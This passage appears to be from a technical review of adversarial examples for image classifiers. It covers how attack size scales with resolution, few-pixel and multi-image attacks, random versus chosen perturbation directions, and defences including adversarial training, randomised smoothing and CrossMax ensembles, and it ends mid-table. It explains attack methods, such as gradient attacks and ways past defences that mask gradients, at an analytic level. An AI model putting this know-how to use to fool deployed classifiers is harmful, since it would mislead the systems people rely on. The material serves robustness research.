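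Shafahi and colleagues had noticed the problem and used it to separate the effect of dimension from that of the data. They enlarged images of digits by replacing each pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. A classifier can undo this by averaging each block, which turns a perturbation of length bε into one of length at most ε. The best achievable L2 distance therefore grows by a factor of b, while the MSE stays the same. In their experiments, the distances for adversarially trained networks doubled each time the resolution doubled, as expected. Ordinary networks became easier to fool as the resolution rose, which they attributed to weak training. They also compared 56 × 56 digits with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have nearly the same number of values, and the CIFAR-10 networks were much easier to attack.

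*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated concentration from samples of real datasets and concluded that it isn't the only reason existing classifiers are vulnerable. The other obvious candidate is the classifier itself. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves that with standard random starting weights, the L2 length of a logit's gradient doesn't depend on the number of inputs, D. To a first approximation, then, the perturbation needed to close a given gap between logits has the same L2 length at every resolution, so its MSE falls in proportion to 1/D.

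To check whether this held after training, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 × 256 by copying pixels. Vulnerability to a fixed change per pixel rose with resolution, as predicted. Copying pixels adds no new information, so the rise can't be due to the data. Strong adversarial training removed the effect.

### Experiments at four resolutions

These ideas give two reference points for how the MSE needed to fool a classifier should change when an image grows from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels and so has 39 times as many values. The MSE should stay the same if the classifier responds to the large image as it would to a magnified small one, and fall by a factor of 39 if its gradients keep the same L2 length.

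Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran this comparison by shrinking high-resolution originals to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels on a side, so the larger images contained real detail. VegSeed has 4,500 photographs of 15 kinds of vegetable seed. Food-30 has 15,000 photographs of 30 dishes. ResynthDB has 17,411 images made by ten AI image generators, and the classifier's task is to identify which generator made each image.

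The experiments used four architectures: MobileNetV3-Small, EfficientNetV2-Small, ResNet-50, and a small classifier on top of a frozen CLIP encoder. Each came in four versions, one with ordinary training, one with adversarial training, and two that first clean the input, one by JPEG compression and the other by denoising. There was a separate network for each combination of resolution and dataset, for a total of 192 networks.

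The attack was projected gradient descent with small steps and practically no limit on the size of the perturbation, and it stopped as soon as the label changed. For each network, they recorded the MSE within which the attack succeeded on 90% of the correctly classified images. The table gives these figures, in millionths, for the most robust network at each resolution, along with the L2 lengths calculated from them. "Hardest target" means the one class that was hardest to reach over all images, whereas Carlini and Wagner's worst case uses the hardest class for each image.

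| Dataset and side in pixels | MSE, untargeted | MSE, average target | MSE, hardest target | Length, untargeted | Length, average target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, 64 | 667 | 2,550 | 4,170 | 2.9 | 5.6 |
| VegSeed, 128 | 100 | 332 | 450 | 2.2 | 4.0 |
| VegSeed, 256 | 73.6 | 160 | 219 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| VegSeed, 400 | 43.2 | 97.1 | 136 | 4.6 | 6.8 |
| Food-30, 64 | 315 | 1,120 | 1,720 | 2.0 | 3.7 |
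| Food-30, 128 | 149 | 472 | 746 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| Food-30, 256 | 86.5 | 253 | 359 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Food-30, 400 | 56.6 | 149 | 250 | 5.2 | 8.5 |
| ResynthDB, 64 | 71.1 | 246 | 459 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| ResynthDB, 128 | 37.5 | 85.1 | 128 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| ResynthDB, 256 | 6.48 | 16.3 | 24.1 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| ResynthDB, 400 | 3.28 | 12.8 | 21.3 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The untargeted MSE fell with each increase in image size. From the smallest images to the largest, it fell by a factor of 6 on Food-30, 15 on VegSeed and 22 on ResynthDB. All three factors lie between the two reference points. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples get easier to make as the dimension grows.

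Measured by L2 length, images mostly get harder to perturb as they get larger. The untargeted length rose by 60% on VegSeed and more than doubled on Food-30. The results for ordinary networks are mixed. For an undefended ResNet-50, the length rose from 0.41 to 0.91 on Food-30 but fell from 0.29 to 0.16 on ResynthDB. MSE is probably a better guide to what a person would notice, since equal MSE means an equal typical change per pixel. But outside ResynthDB, these results give little support to the claim that larger images lie closer to a boundary in L2 distance.

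Perturbations that moved an image to a chosen class were on average 1.5 to 2 times as long as untargeted ones, and 1.7 to 2.6 times as long for the hardest class. The paper compares MSE, so its ratios are roughly the squares of these. Perturbations reached the target class for every pair of source and target classes. As image size increased, the average length ratio fell from 1.95 to 1.50 on VegSeed and from 1.89 to 1.62 on Food-30. On ResynthDB it fell and then rose, ending slightly above where it began.

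The gap in MSE between targeted and untargeted attacks shrank on all three datasets, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues interpret as agreeing with their theorem. This is weak evidence, because MSE is divided by D, and a larger D makes almost any gap shrink. Measured in L2 length, the gap on Food-30 grew from 1.7 to 3.2.

The trend is harder to interpret because the most robust network varies with resolution. On ResynthDB it was an adversarially trained MobileNet at 64 and 128 pixels, an EfficientNet at 256 and the CLIP classifier with JPEG compression at 400. The adversarial training may also have been weaker for large images. The training attack took at most 200 steps of size 0.01, so if that size is an L2 length, no training perturbation could be longer than 2. A perturbation of that length has an MSE of 326 millionths at 64 pixels but 8 millionths at 400. Training with the same MSE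 at every resolution would show how much of the trend remains.

### Changing only a few pixel values

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019), in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*, explain targeted attacks without assumptions about volumes. They point out that real photographs may all lie deep inside their class's region, so a theorem about most points in the region need not hold for them. They count how many pixel values the attacker must change, where each can change by any amount.

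The analysis begins with a space that m flat boundaries cut into cells, each with a label. Each boundary has a linear expression whose sign shows which side a point is on, so a list of m signs identifies a cell.

In an example with three boundaries, the three expressions equal (0.2, −0.1, 0.05) for the original image. Raising pixel A by 1 adds (−2, 1, −1) to these values, and raising pixel B by 1 adds (1, 1, 3). The attacker wants to reach the cell with signs (−, +, +). Changing A alone can't do this, because the first two signs require raising A by more than 0.1, but the third value turns negative once A rises by more than 0.05. Changing B alone can't either, because the first sign requires lowering B and the second requires raising it. Raising both by 0.25 gives (−0.05, 0.4, 0.55), which is in the target cell. Lowering B alone by 0.25 gives (−0.05, −0.35, −0.7), which is in a third cell.

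If the changes can be as large as needed, adjusting these two pixels is enough to reach six of the eight cells from any starting point. Adjusting almost any third pixel as well makes the other two cells reachable, because three independent adjustments can set three numbers to any values.

With m boundaries, changing a pair of pixel values can reach 2m sign patterns, and an image with D values has about D²/2 pairs. Together, the pairs should cover most of the 2^m patterns once D exceeds roughly √(2^m/m). For twenty boundaries, which can make over a million patterns, this threshold is only about 230. Shamir and colleagues tested this on random boundaries with D = 250. The pairs covered about 35% of the patterns, less than a count that ignores overlaps would suggest, and the coverage rose quickly towards 100% as D increased.

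A neural network with m classes has nonlinear decision boundaries, but it still chooses the label from m logits. The attacker picks a photograph that already has the target label and tries to give the original picture the same logits. With m pixels free to change, the network is locally a linear map from m numbers to m numbers, which the attacker can normally invert. The attacker uses the inverse to move the picture in small steps towards the desired logits, solving again whenever a ReLU unit switches and changes the map. One extra pixel helps if the attacker gets stuck at one of these switches. The attack therefore needs about m + 1 pixels, regardless of the picture's size.

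Shamir and colleagues made a small ten-class digit network classify an image of a 7 as each of the other digits by changing the same 11 of its 784 pixels in different ways. They found no solution with 10 pixels. Many of their 1,000 runs failed to reach a solution, and they did not restrict pixel values to the range of a real image.

Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps pixel values valid, and on digits it changed 16 pixels for an average target. On ImageNet it changed 48 pixels in the best case, 410 on average and 5,200 in the worst case. The predicted number was about 1,001. The average can be lower than that because the attack only has to make the target's logit the largest, not reproduce all of another picture's logits. The worst case is probably higher because each pixel can change only within the valid range.

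### Many targets at once

Both arguments concern one picture at a time, so neither shows that a single perturbation can send many pictures to their targets.

The concentration argument also applies to perturbations. Suppose there are 160 pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, and a random perturbation with values between −0.5 and 0.5 has a 1/1,000 chance of moving each picture into its target class, independently of the others. The perturbations that work for all 160 pictures then fill a fraction 10^−480 of the cube of possible perturbations. By the inequality in step 2, half of all perturbations are still within about 19 of one that works, or 12/255 per value. This distance grows with the square root of the number of pictures, as it does in the half-space model. If the chance for each target were one in a million, the distance would be about 27.

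This calculation is an illustration, and it starts from a picture buried in noise, since a random perturbation from that cube has a length of about 112. It makes it less surprising that Fort could attack noise images as easily as photographs. It doesn't show that a multi-attack exists within a distance of 19 from an unperturbed picture, where small perturbations mostly leave the labels unchanged and the probability of reaching a random target is far below 1/1,000.

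The few-pixels argument seems to extend more directly. Applying the same perturbation to n pictures is like running one large network with n × m logits, so about n × m + 1 pixel values should be enough to control all of them. For Fort's 128 pictures and ten classes, that is 1,281 of the 3,072 available. But the method of Shamir and colleagues has to start from an input that already has the desired labels. Any photograph of the target class will do for one picture, but a multi-attack would have to start from a perturbation that already sends every picture to its target, which is what the attacker is trying to find. Such a perturbation may not exist, since some label patterns were impossible even in the two-pixel classifier.

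## How the label changes with direction and step size

The distances in the previous section are the shortest that attacks could find, so they apply only to carefully chosen directions. In most other directions, an image can move much farther before its label changes, though an attacker can also find lines along which the label changes many times.

### Random directions

Take the half-space model, with one flat boundary at a distance t from the image. If a step makes an angle θ with the shortest route to the boundary, only the share cos θ of its length brings the image closer. The distance to the boundary in that direction is therefore

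t / cos θ

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses this relation to explain why a good starting direction helps an attacker who sees only the labels. In the two-pixel example, the mid-grey picture is 0.2 from the dog region along the shortest direction, (0.6, 0.8). The direction straight to the right has a cosine of 0.6 with that one, so the label changes to dog after a step of 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33.

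In D dimensions, choose any D perpendicular directions. The squares of their cosines with the shortest route add up to 1. A random direction is equally likely to be any of them, so its squared cosine averages 1/D, and

distance in a random direction ≈ t√D

Reaching a flat boundary in a random direction typically takes a step about √D times the shortest distance, where D is the number of dimensions. That is 55 times for 3,072 dimensions and 388 times for 150,528. Half of all random directions point away from the boundary, and the attacker has to reverse those. A random step of length t√D changes each pixel value by about t, whatever the dimension. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner's average distance to the nearest wrong class was 0.17. A step of that length in the best direction changes each value by less than one brightness level on average, while a random direction needs a change of about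 43 levels.

With many classes, a random step can be somewhat shorter and still change the label, because it can cross any of their boundaries. If 999 boundaries were all at distance t in unrelated directions, a random step in 150,528 dimensions would typically need to be about 120t long instead of 388t. In practice, most boundaries are further away than the nearest one, so the reduction is probably smaller.

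The gap between random and chosen directions appears even in untrained classifiers. In a linear classifier with random weights, the shortest perturbation that changes the label is about 1/√D as long as the image, while one in a random direction has to be roughly as long as the image. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) proves that random convolutional networks also have adversarial perturbations about 1/√D as long as the image, and that a single gradient step finds one. The proof assumes a fixed depth and layers that don't widen too quickly.

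In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) compared adversarial and random perturbations on trained networks. They attacked each image, recorded the length of the smallest successful perturbation, and then tried 2,000 random perturbations of up to 2, 5 or 10 times that length. The table gives the share of successfully attacked test images that the network also mislabeled under at least one random perturbation.

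| Images | Up to 2 times | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, pairs of classes | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion MNIST, pairs of classes | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| Traffic signs, pairs of classes | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | not measured | not measured | 1.4% |

Random noise is far less effective than an attack, especially on the largest images, but it still works much more often than it would if the boundary were flat. At 3,072 dimensions, 2,000 tries with random perturbations ten times as long as the shortest one that changes the label succeeded on 41% of images. A random perturbation of that length should cross a flat boundary about once in 70 million tries, so 2,000 tries should succeed on only about 3 images in 100,000.

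Much of this difference could arise because the attacks overestimate the distance to the boundary. If the true distance were 60% of the length an attack found, 2,000 random tries at ten times the attack's length would succeed on about half of the images. An error of that size would explain none of the successes on ImageNet, where the attack's length would have to be about ten times the true distance. Boundaries that curve towards the image are another possible cause.

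Sutton and colleagues also show that the gap disappears if the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero quickly enough as the dimension grows, because random noise of a fixed size then keeps a fixed chance of crossing the boundary. So the combination they found in practice, resistance to noise and weakness to attacks, requires images to lie some distance from the boundary.

### Attacks within a random subspace

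An attacker who can search a random subspace of m dimensions does much better than one who has to follow a single random line. By the formula given earlier for random slices, t√(D/m), the boundary is only ten times the shortest distance away when the attacker has 1% of the dimensions. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove the formula for linear classifiers and extend it to curved boundaries that are flat enough. They measure flatness by the radius q of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side at its most curved point. For large m, their condition is roughly

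q ≥ 5t × D/m

The factor D/m appears because the boundary can bend further away over a longer step. Over a sideways distance of t√(D/m), a boundary with radius q bends by about t²D/(2mq), which is t/10 when q is the smallest radius the condition allows. At m = D/100, that smallest radius is 500t. If the boundaries with all nearby classes meet the condition, then under the theorem the true length is between about 0.9 and 1.5 times the prediction.

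Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on two small networks for digits and CIFAR-10 and two larger ones for ImageNet, with 1,000 images per network. The measured length averaged between 1.00 and 1.01 times the prediction at m = D/4, and between 1.04 and 1.10 times at m = D/100. This is strong evidence that the boundaries of these networks are nearly flat on that scale. However, the smallest m tested was D/100, so the measurements don't directly test the factor of √D for a single random direction (m = 1).

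The subspace can also be chosen deliberately. In one demonstration, Fawzi and colleagues limited the perturbation to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various positions and sizes in a photograph. An imperceptible mixture of these words made the network label the photograph a pineapple.

The dependence on m is different for other norms. If the change per pixel value is limited, the possible shift in a linear logit is proportional to the number of values available, so an attacker with a tenth of them needs ten times the change per value to produce the same shift. The perturbation's L2 length grows only 3.2-fold. Godfrey and colleagues found both patterns on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet while keeping pixel values in range. The attacks' success rate dropped significantly only when the attacker had less than about 10% of the dimensions.

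The formula worked less well for perturbations limited by their L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. That makes sense, because the smallest perturbation by this norm puts the whole change into the most sensitive pixel value, and a random selection of pixel values may not include it.

### Counting the directions that cause errors

The same geometry limits how many perpendicular directions can lead to an error. Suppose each perturbation may have a length of up to ε. It crosses a flat boundary only if its cosine with the shortest route is at least t/ε. Since the squared cosines of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, the number of directions that work is at most

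(ε/t)²

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) prove in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* that an attacker can reach this limit, rounded down, as long as it is no larger than D. The attacker chooses directions that are perpendicular to each other and all make the same angle with the gradient. The researchers then tested how many of these perturbations fooled a network.

With a length limit of 5, images of handwritten digits had an average of 44 perpendicular directions on a fully connected network, and the most vulnerable images had over 200. By the formula, these counts correspond to boundaries about 0.75 and 0.35 away. On a convolutional network, the average was 15. Carlini and Wagner measured an average distance of 1.36 on a different digit network, for which the formula gives 13.5 directions. The two numbers are close, though the agreement may be partly luck.

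These directions extend beyond the linear piece that contains the image. When Tramèr and colleagues restricted perturbations to that piece, they found fewer than three perpendicular directions on average. The fully connected network therefore behaves almost linearly over much longer distances than any one piece covers.

Random perturbations of length 5 from the space spanned by the larger set of 44 directions fooled the fully connected network 99% of the time. If the boundary were flat, every mixture of these directions with positive weights would fool the network, but only about 16% of mixtures would if negative weights were equally likely. The 99% rate therefore probably applies to mixtures with positive weights, because otherwise the boundary would have to curve around the image.

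*Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) repeated the count on ImageNet with 500 images per network. It changed pixel values by at most 4, 10 or 16 brightness levels and stopped counting at 100 directions. On a standard Inception network, it found more than 50 directions for 30% of the images.

In an adversarially trained version, about 80% of the images had no adversarial directions aligned with the gradient at the two larger limits, while most of the others had at least 90 such directions. The paper links the zero counts to gradient masking, where the gradient stops pointing towards a boundary that may still be near. A zero count by this method is therefore weak evidence that an image is safe.

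A high count of perpendicular adversarial directions doesn't imply many regions either. If the attacker's length limit is ten times the distance to a flat boundary, there are 100 mutually perpendicular directions that cross the boundary into the same region.

### Several chosen labels along one line

Goodfellow and colleagues had argued early on that adversarial examples fill continuous stretches of the line through an image in the gradient-sign direction, as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts. Fort made lines of this kind to order. Starting from an image X_0, Fort looked for a single perturbation P whose multiples each produce a chosen label:

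label of (X_0 + iP) = c_i, for i = 1, 2, 3, …

This is a multi-attack on copies of one image, except that each copy receives a different multiple of P. The loss is the same as before, but by the chain rule the gradient from the i-th point has an extra factor of i. Distant points therefore influence P more than near ones with similar gradients.

In the first example, adding P to a 32 × 32 picture of an airplane makes ResNet50 assign ImageNet class 111. Adding 2P gives class 222, and 3P, 4P and 5P give 333, 444 and 555. The labels also hold for a range of multiples around each whole number. A second line starts from a picture of a container ship, at a higher resolution, and passes through classes 0, 100, 200 and so on up to 900 at its first ten multiples. (Fort's text describes this line as having nine steps, but the figure lists ten.)

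A linear classifier can do some of this. Along the line X_0 + αP, the logit of class k is

z_k + α × s_k

where z_k is its value at the starting image and s_k is the amount that each P adds. Suppose class a has the largest logit at α = 1 and class b at α = 2. The logit of b must grow faster, but it must still be behind at α = 1, so it must have started lower. The labels along a line can therefore appear only in descending order of their starting logits, and no label can return once the line has left its region.

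In the two-pixel example, the logits for the mid-grey picture are 3 for cat, 2 for dog and 1.5 for ship. Adding the perturbation (0.01, 0.25) once changes the label from cat to dog, and adding it twice changes the label to ship. No perturbation can produce ship first and then dog.

If the order of Fort's classes were unrelated to the starting logits, the five labels would have a 1 in 120 chance of being in the right order, and the ten labels a chance of about 1 in 3.6 million. The longer line is therefore good evidence that the network's response is nonlinear, with the logits rising at different rates in different places. Like the pictures on planes, it is not evidence of a huge number of regions, because one suitably placed region per class would be enough to produce it.

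### One label at every scale

Fort also optimised a perturbation to give the same label at every whole multiple from 1 to 60. It changes the label of a picture of a red-breasted merganser, a kind of duck, to nematode. The new label also holds between the whole multiples and up to about 160.

In a linear classifier, keeping the same label at every step is easier than changing it at every step. If the perturbation P raises the logit of "nematode" faster than all the others and is long enough to cross the boundary into that class, every larger multiple of P also produces the label "nematode". The experiment shows that one region of a real network can also extend a long way in a chosen direction.

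Much of that distance may lie outside the set of valid images. Fort doesn't describe a step that keeps pixel values between 0 and 255. Without one, any value that P changes by more than 4.3 brightness levels will have left that range by the 60th multiple, whatever its starting value. By the 160th, a change of 1.6 levels is enough. If the program clipped the values, each one that P changes would eventually stay at 0 or 255, and the picture and its label would stop changing.

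### The far end of a line

Without clipping, a line continues forever, and the theorem of Hein and colleagues on high confidence far from the training data explains what happens far along it. The proof relies on a ReLU network having finitely many linear pieces, all convex. A straight line can't return to a convex piece after leaving it, so after a finite number of crossings it must enter one and stay there.

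Inside that last piece, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless there is a tie for the fastest rate, the class whose logit rises fastest eventually has the largest logit, and its lead keeps growing, so its probability approaches 1. Hein and colleagues state the theorem for lines that start at the all-zero input, but the argument works from any starting image. It also covers ResNet50, which consists of layers of this type.

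The label along the nematode line must therefore eventually stop changing. The theorem doesn't give the distance at which this happens, but the label was still changing near the 160th multiple. That change may have occurred because another class's logit had been rising faster for some time, or because the line entered a new piece.

Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform noise by increasing factors until a network was 99.9% confident in some class. The median factor over 10,000 trials was 1.5 for a network trained on digits, 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for photographs of house numbers.

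Most of these enlarged inputs were not valid images. But when Hein and colleagues clipped every value to the range from 0 to 1, at least 98.7% of the inputs on each dataset still had a confidence above 95%. With a factor of 8.1, clipping sets about 88% of the values in such an image to 1, so the CIFAR-10 network was typically confident about a nearly white picture with scattered darker specks. Salvatore and colleagues also found confident inputs of every class without leaving the valid range.

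Training can delay this effect. Hein and colleagues trained a second CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence on noise images and on the nearby inputs where its confidence was highest. The median factor rose from 8.1 to 45.3, and only 3.4% of the inputs had a confidence above 95% after being moved back into range. The network still became confident far enough out, as the theorem requires.

### Direction, size and confidence

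When a picture moves in a straight line, the direction determines how fast each logit of a linear classifier rises or falls, and therefore which labels appear and in what order. The step size determines how far the picture gets through that sequence. The table tracks the mid-grey picture as it moves in each of five directions to the edge of the square of valid pictures.

| Direction | Distance to the first boundary | Labels in order | Confidence at the edge |
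|---|---|---|---|
| Straight towards ship, (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.15 | cat, ship | 0.99 |
| Straight towards dog, (0.6, 0.8) | 0.20 | cat, dog | 0.87 |
| Almost straight up, (0.04, 1) | 0.24 | cat, dog, ship | 0.50 |
| Right, (1, 0) | 0.33 | cat, dog | 0.62 |
| Down, (0, −1) | none | cat | 0.94 |

In the first direction, a larger step raises the classifier's confidence that the picture is a ship. The second direction is the shortest route to the dog region, but the picture reaches the limits on pixel values before the classifier's confidence reaches 90%, so these limits can prevent a high-confidence mistake even where they allow a less confident one. In the third direction, a larger step changes the label from dog to ship, and in the last, it raises the classifier's confidence that the picture is a cat.

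In a deep network the rates also change along the way, so size can matter in more complicated ways, as it does in Fort's lines. Close to the image, though, the measurements by Fawzi and colleagues suggest that treating the boundary as flat is a good approximation. If the logits also change at a steady rate and only two classes matter, it is easy to work out how much further an attacker must go to get a confident mistake. For a starting confidence p_0 and a desired confidence p in the wrong class,

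total distance / distance to the boundary = 1 + ln[p / (1 − p)] / ln[p_0 / (1 − p_0)]

To reach 90% confidence in the wrong class, the attacker has to move the input 1.75 times as far as the boundary if the network started with 95% confidence in the correct class, and 1.32 times as far if it started with 99.9%. If it started with 65%, which is typical of networks trained to resist attacks, the factor is 4.5. This ratio is the same in every direction, because a poor direction lengthens both distances by the same factor. A random direction therefore needs a step about √D times as long as the best direction does, both to cross the boundary and to reach high confidence.

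Further past the boundary, the confidence is so close to 1 that it hardly changes. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss for the predicted label shrinks along with the remaining probability, and a computer may round it to zero. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that, in networks trained for many passes after their test loss was lowest, gradients were more likely to vanish at points further from the boundary, and many were exactly zero. An attack that follows this loss from a point with zero gradient has no direction to move in, even if a short perturbation along the gradient of the logits would change the label.

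## What the geometry means for defences

Fort estimates that 10^O(100) regions surround each image, and concludes that this is a serious problem for defences that try to exhaust the adversarial examples. Fort only states this conclusion, but the reasoning is easy to fill in. A defender can find an adversarial example, label it correctly and add it to the training data. If 10^100 regions surround each image and each region needs its own example, no training set can be large enough. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, list a CIFAR-10 network trained on 500 million synthetic images, but even that many would cover a negligible fraction of the regions.

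The count is doubtful, since one region per class near each image could be enough for a multi-attack. Even if the count is right, the argument holds only if each region has to be corrected separately.

A single change to a classifier can remove many regions at once. The made-up classifier with about 10^481 separate cat regions around one picture labels an input "cat" when a certain sum of absolute values is below 0.5. The sum is never negative, so lowering the threshold to 0 removes all of those regions. Regions in a trained network also share their weights. ResNet50 has about 25 million weights, far too few to adjust 10^100 regions independently, so any change to the weights moves many boundaries together. This doesn't always help the defender. Stalder and colleagues note that training against one kind of attack can make a network more vulnerable to another.

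A defender could not list every neighbouring image even if there were only two regions. A limit of 8/255 leaves up to 17 choices per pixel value, so a CIFAR-10 picture has up to 17^3,072, or about 10^3,780, neighbours within the limit. The best networks still withstand strong attacks on three quarters of the test set, so robustness does not require listing them. Fort's argument does hold against a defence that memorises individual adversarial examples.

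### Changing a whole neighbourhood

**Adversarial training** looks for weights that make the following quantity small:

average over training images of [largest loss at any point within ε of the image]

At each training step, an attack such as projected gradient descent searches the neighbourhood around a training example for the point with the largest loss, and the program adjusts the weights to lower the loss there. If the network labels the worst point in the neighbourhood correctly, it labels all the others correctly too.

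In the two-pixel classifier, correcting one example can correct a whole neighbourhood. Suppose the defender wants every picture within an L2 distance of 0.2 of the mid-grey cat to be classified as a cat. An attack of that length towards ship ends at (0.34, 0.62), where the ship logit is 2.94 and the cat logit is 2.44. Adding 0.6 to the constant in the cat logit corrects this point. It also increases the distance from the mid-grey cat to the ship boundary from 0.15 to 0.21, and to the dog boundary from 0.20 to 0.32, so every picture within 0.2 is now classified as a cat. But the dog picture at (0.9, 0.5), which was only 0.04 from the boundary, is now classified as a cat too.

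Adversarial training gives no guarantee for a deep network, because the attack used in training may miss the worst point. It also takes about nine times the computation of ordinary training, according to Stalder and colleagues, and it may need more data. Salvatore and colleagues cite a proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, in a simple model with Gaussian data, the number of examples needed for robustness grows at least as fast as √D. That increase is significant, but it gives no reason to expect a number anything like 10^100.

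**Randomised smoothing** does give a guarantee. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, describe the procedure: train a network on noisy images, then classify perhaps 1,000 noisy copies of each new picture and combine the predictions. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and the network gives a share p of all possible noisy copies the label "cat", with p above one half. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved a guarantee for the majority vote, which in its simplest form says that the vote stays "cat" for every perturbation with an L2 length below

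σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The proof compares the real cat region with a half-space that contains the same share of the noisy copies. When the picture moves, no region of that share can lose votes faster than a half-space whose boundary lies directly ahead. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the guaranteed distance is 0.58.

The formula doesn't depend on the number of wrong regions. If 1% of the noisy copies land in wrong regions, the guarantee is the same whether there is one such region or 10^100 tiny ones.

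The guaranteed distances are short, however. The defender has to estimate p from a sample, and so can never know that it is exactly 1. If all 1,000 copies agree, the defender can be 99.9% sure that p is at least 0.993, which gives a distance of 0.62 for σ = 0.25. Covering every perturbation within 8/255 on CIFAR-10 requires an L2 distance of 1.74. To guarantee that distance with 1,000 copies, σ would have to be about 0.7, and noise that strong obscures most of the picture.

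### Robust accuracy in 2026

Bunzel compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard in 2026 with ordinary classifiers. The table lists the most robust model for each combination of dataset and perturbation limit. The robust accuracies come from AutoAttack, a standard series of four attacks.

| Images | Limit | Robust accuracy | Accuracy without attack | Best ordinary classifier |
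|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

The ImageNet limit allows half as much change per pixel value as the CIFAR-10 limit, so the two robust accuracies are not directly comparable.

Robust networks also make more mistakes on unperturbed images. Part of the gap in the table exists because the best ordinary classifiers have better designs and more data. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet.

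Defences have improved slowly. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 46% in 2017 to 75% in 2024, and the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Stalder and colleagues have since reported 74.32%, just below the record, by combining adversarial training with noise and filtering.

### Whether robustness requires fewer dimensions

Salvatore and colleagues argue that a network can't become fully robust until its high-confidence regions have about as few dimensions as the corresponding human categories. In the abstract they write that robustness "cannot be attained without" this, but elsewhere they call it a likely prerequisite.

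The trend across 18 networks is only a correlation. None of the networks was trained to have low-dimensional regions, which makes the correlation more interesting but also means that nobody changed the dimension and measured the effect on robustness. Adversarial training might improve robustness by pushing the regions of wrong classes away from photographs, and lower their dimension only as a side effect. The sample also leaves out networks with gradient masking, because sampling their regions would have taken much more computation.

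A network can resist small perturbations even if its high-confidence regions aren't low-dimensional. Suppose every picture is either nearly white or nearly black, and a network classifies it by average brightness, with logits that change steeply around 0.5. Each of the two high-confidence regions then fills almost half of the input cube and extends widely in all 3,072 directions. Yet no change of 8/255 per value can alter the label of any of these pictures, because they are all far from the boundary.

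Low dimension could still be necessary for robustness on photographs, whose classes are much harder to separate. One test would be to train networks to have lower-dimensional high-confidence regions without showing them adversarial examples, and see whether robust accuracy rises. The scale of the logits would have to stay fixed, because it affects these regions but not robust accuracy. One highly robust photograph classifier with high-dimensional regions would show that low dimension isn't necessary.

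### Several models and several resolutions

Averaging several ordinary networks gives little protection. Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024), in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, combined ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, and robust accuracy at 8/255 was still about 0%. The half-space model suggests why. Fooling all ten networks with one perturbation is like a multi-attack, because the perturbation has to cross a boundary in each network. If the directions are perpendicular and the distances equal, it has to be √10 (about 3.2) times as long as for one network. Carlini and Wagner's average distance of 0.17 to the nearest wrong class becomes 0.54, less than a third of the L2 length that the 8/255 limit allows.

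Real networks may be even easier to fool with a single shared perturbation. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports that when the networks in an ensemble share an architecture, standard projected gradient descent finds perturbations that fool all of them.

The first part of Fort and Lakshminarayanan's three-part defence gives the network several versions of the picture at once, at resolutions of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, with random noise, shifts, and changes of contrast and colour. The second takes predictions from intermediate layers as well as the last one. They had found that when an attack changes the last layer's prediction from dog to car, the predictions from most earlier layers are still dog.

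The third part, CrossMax, replaces the average with a rule that a single overconfident prediction can't dominate. It subtracts each predictor's largest logit from all its logits, then subtracts each class's largest remaining value from all the values for that class, and takes the median for each class (or the third-highest value when combining layers). Suppose two predictors give cat and dog the logits 2 and 0, and an attacker has pushed a third to 0 and 20. The averages are 1.3 and 6.7, so dog wins. CrossMax gives cat 0 and dog −2, so cat wins.

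Fort and Lakshminarayanan combined three such networks and reported robust accuracies of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at 8/255, without adversarial training. Adding some adversarial training raised these to 78% and 51%, which would have been records. The CIFAR-10 figures come from only 128 test images, so the standard error is about 4 percentage points.

Zhang and colleagues then tested a version trained with the official code. They found that the random changes and CrossMax made the loss so irregular that ordinary attacks couldn't follow its slope, even though adversarial examples were nearby. Their main attack improved in stages:

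| Attack at 8/255 | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
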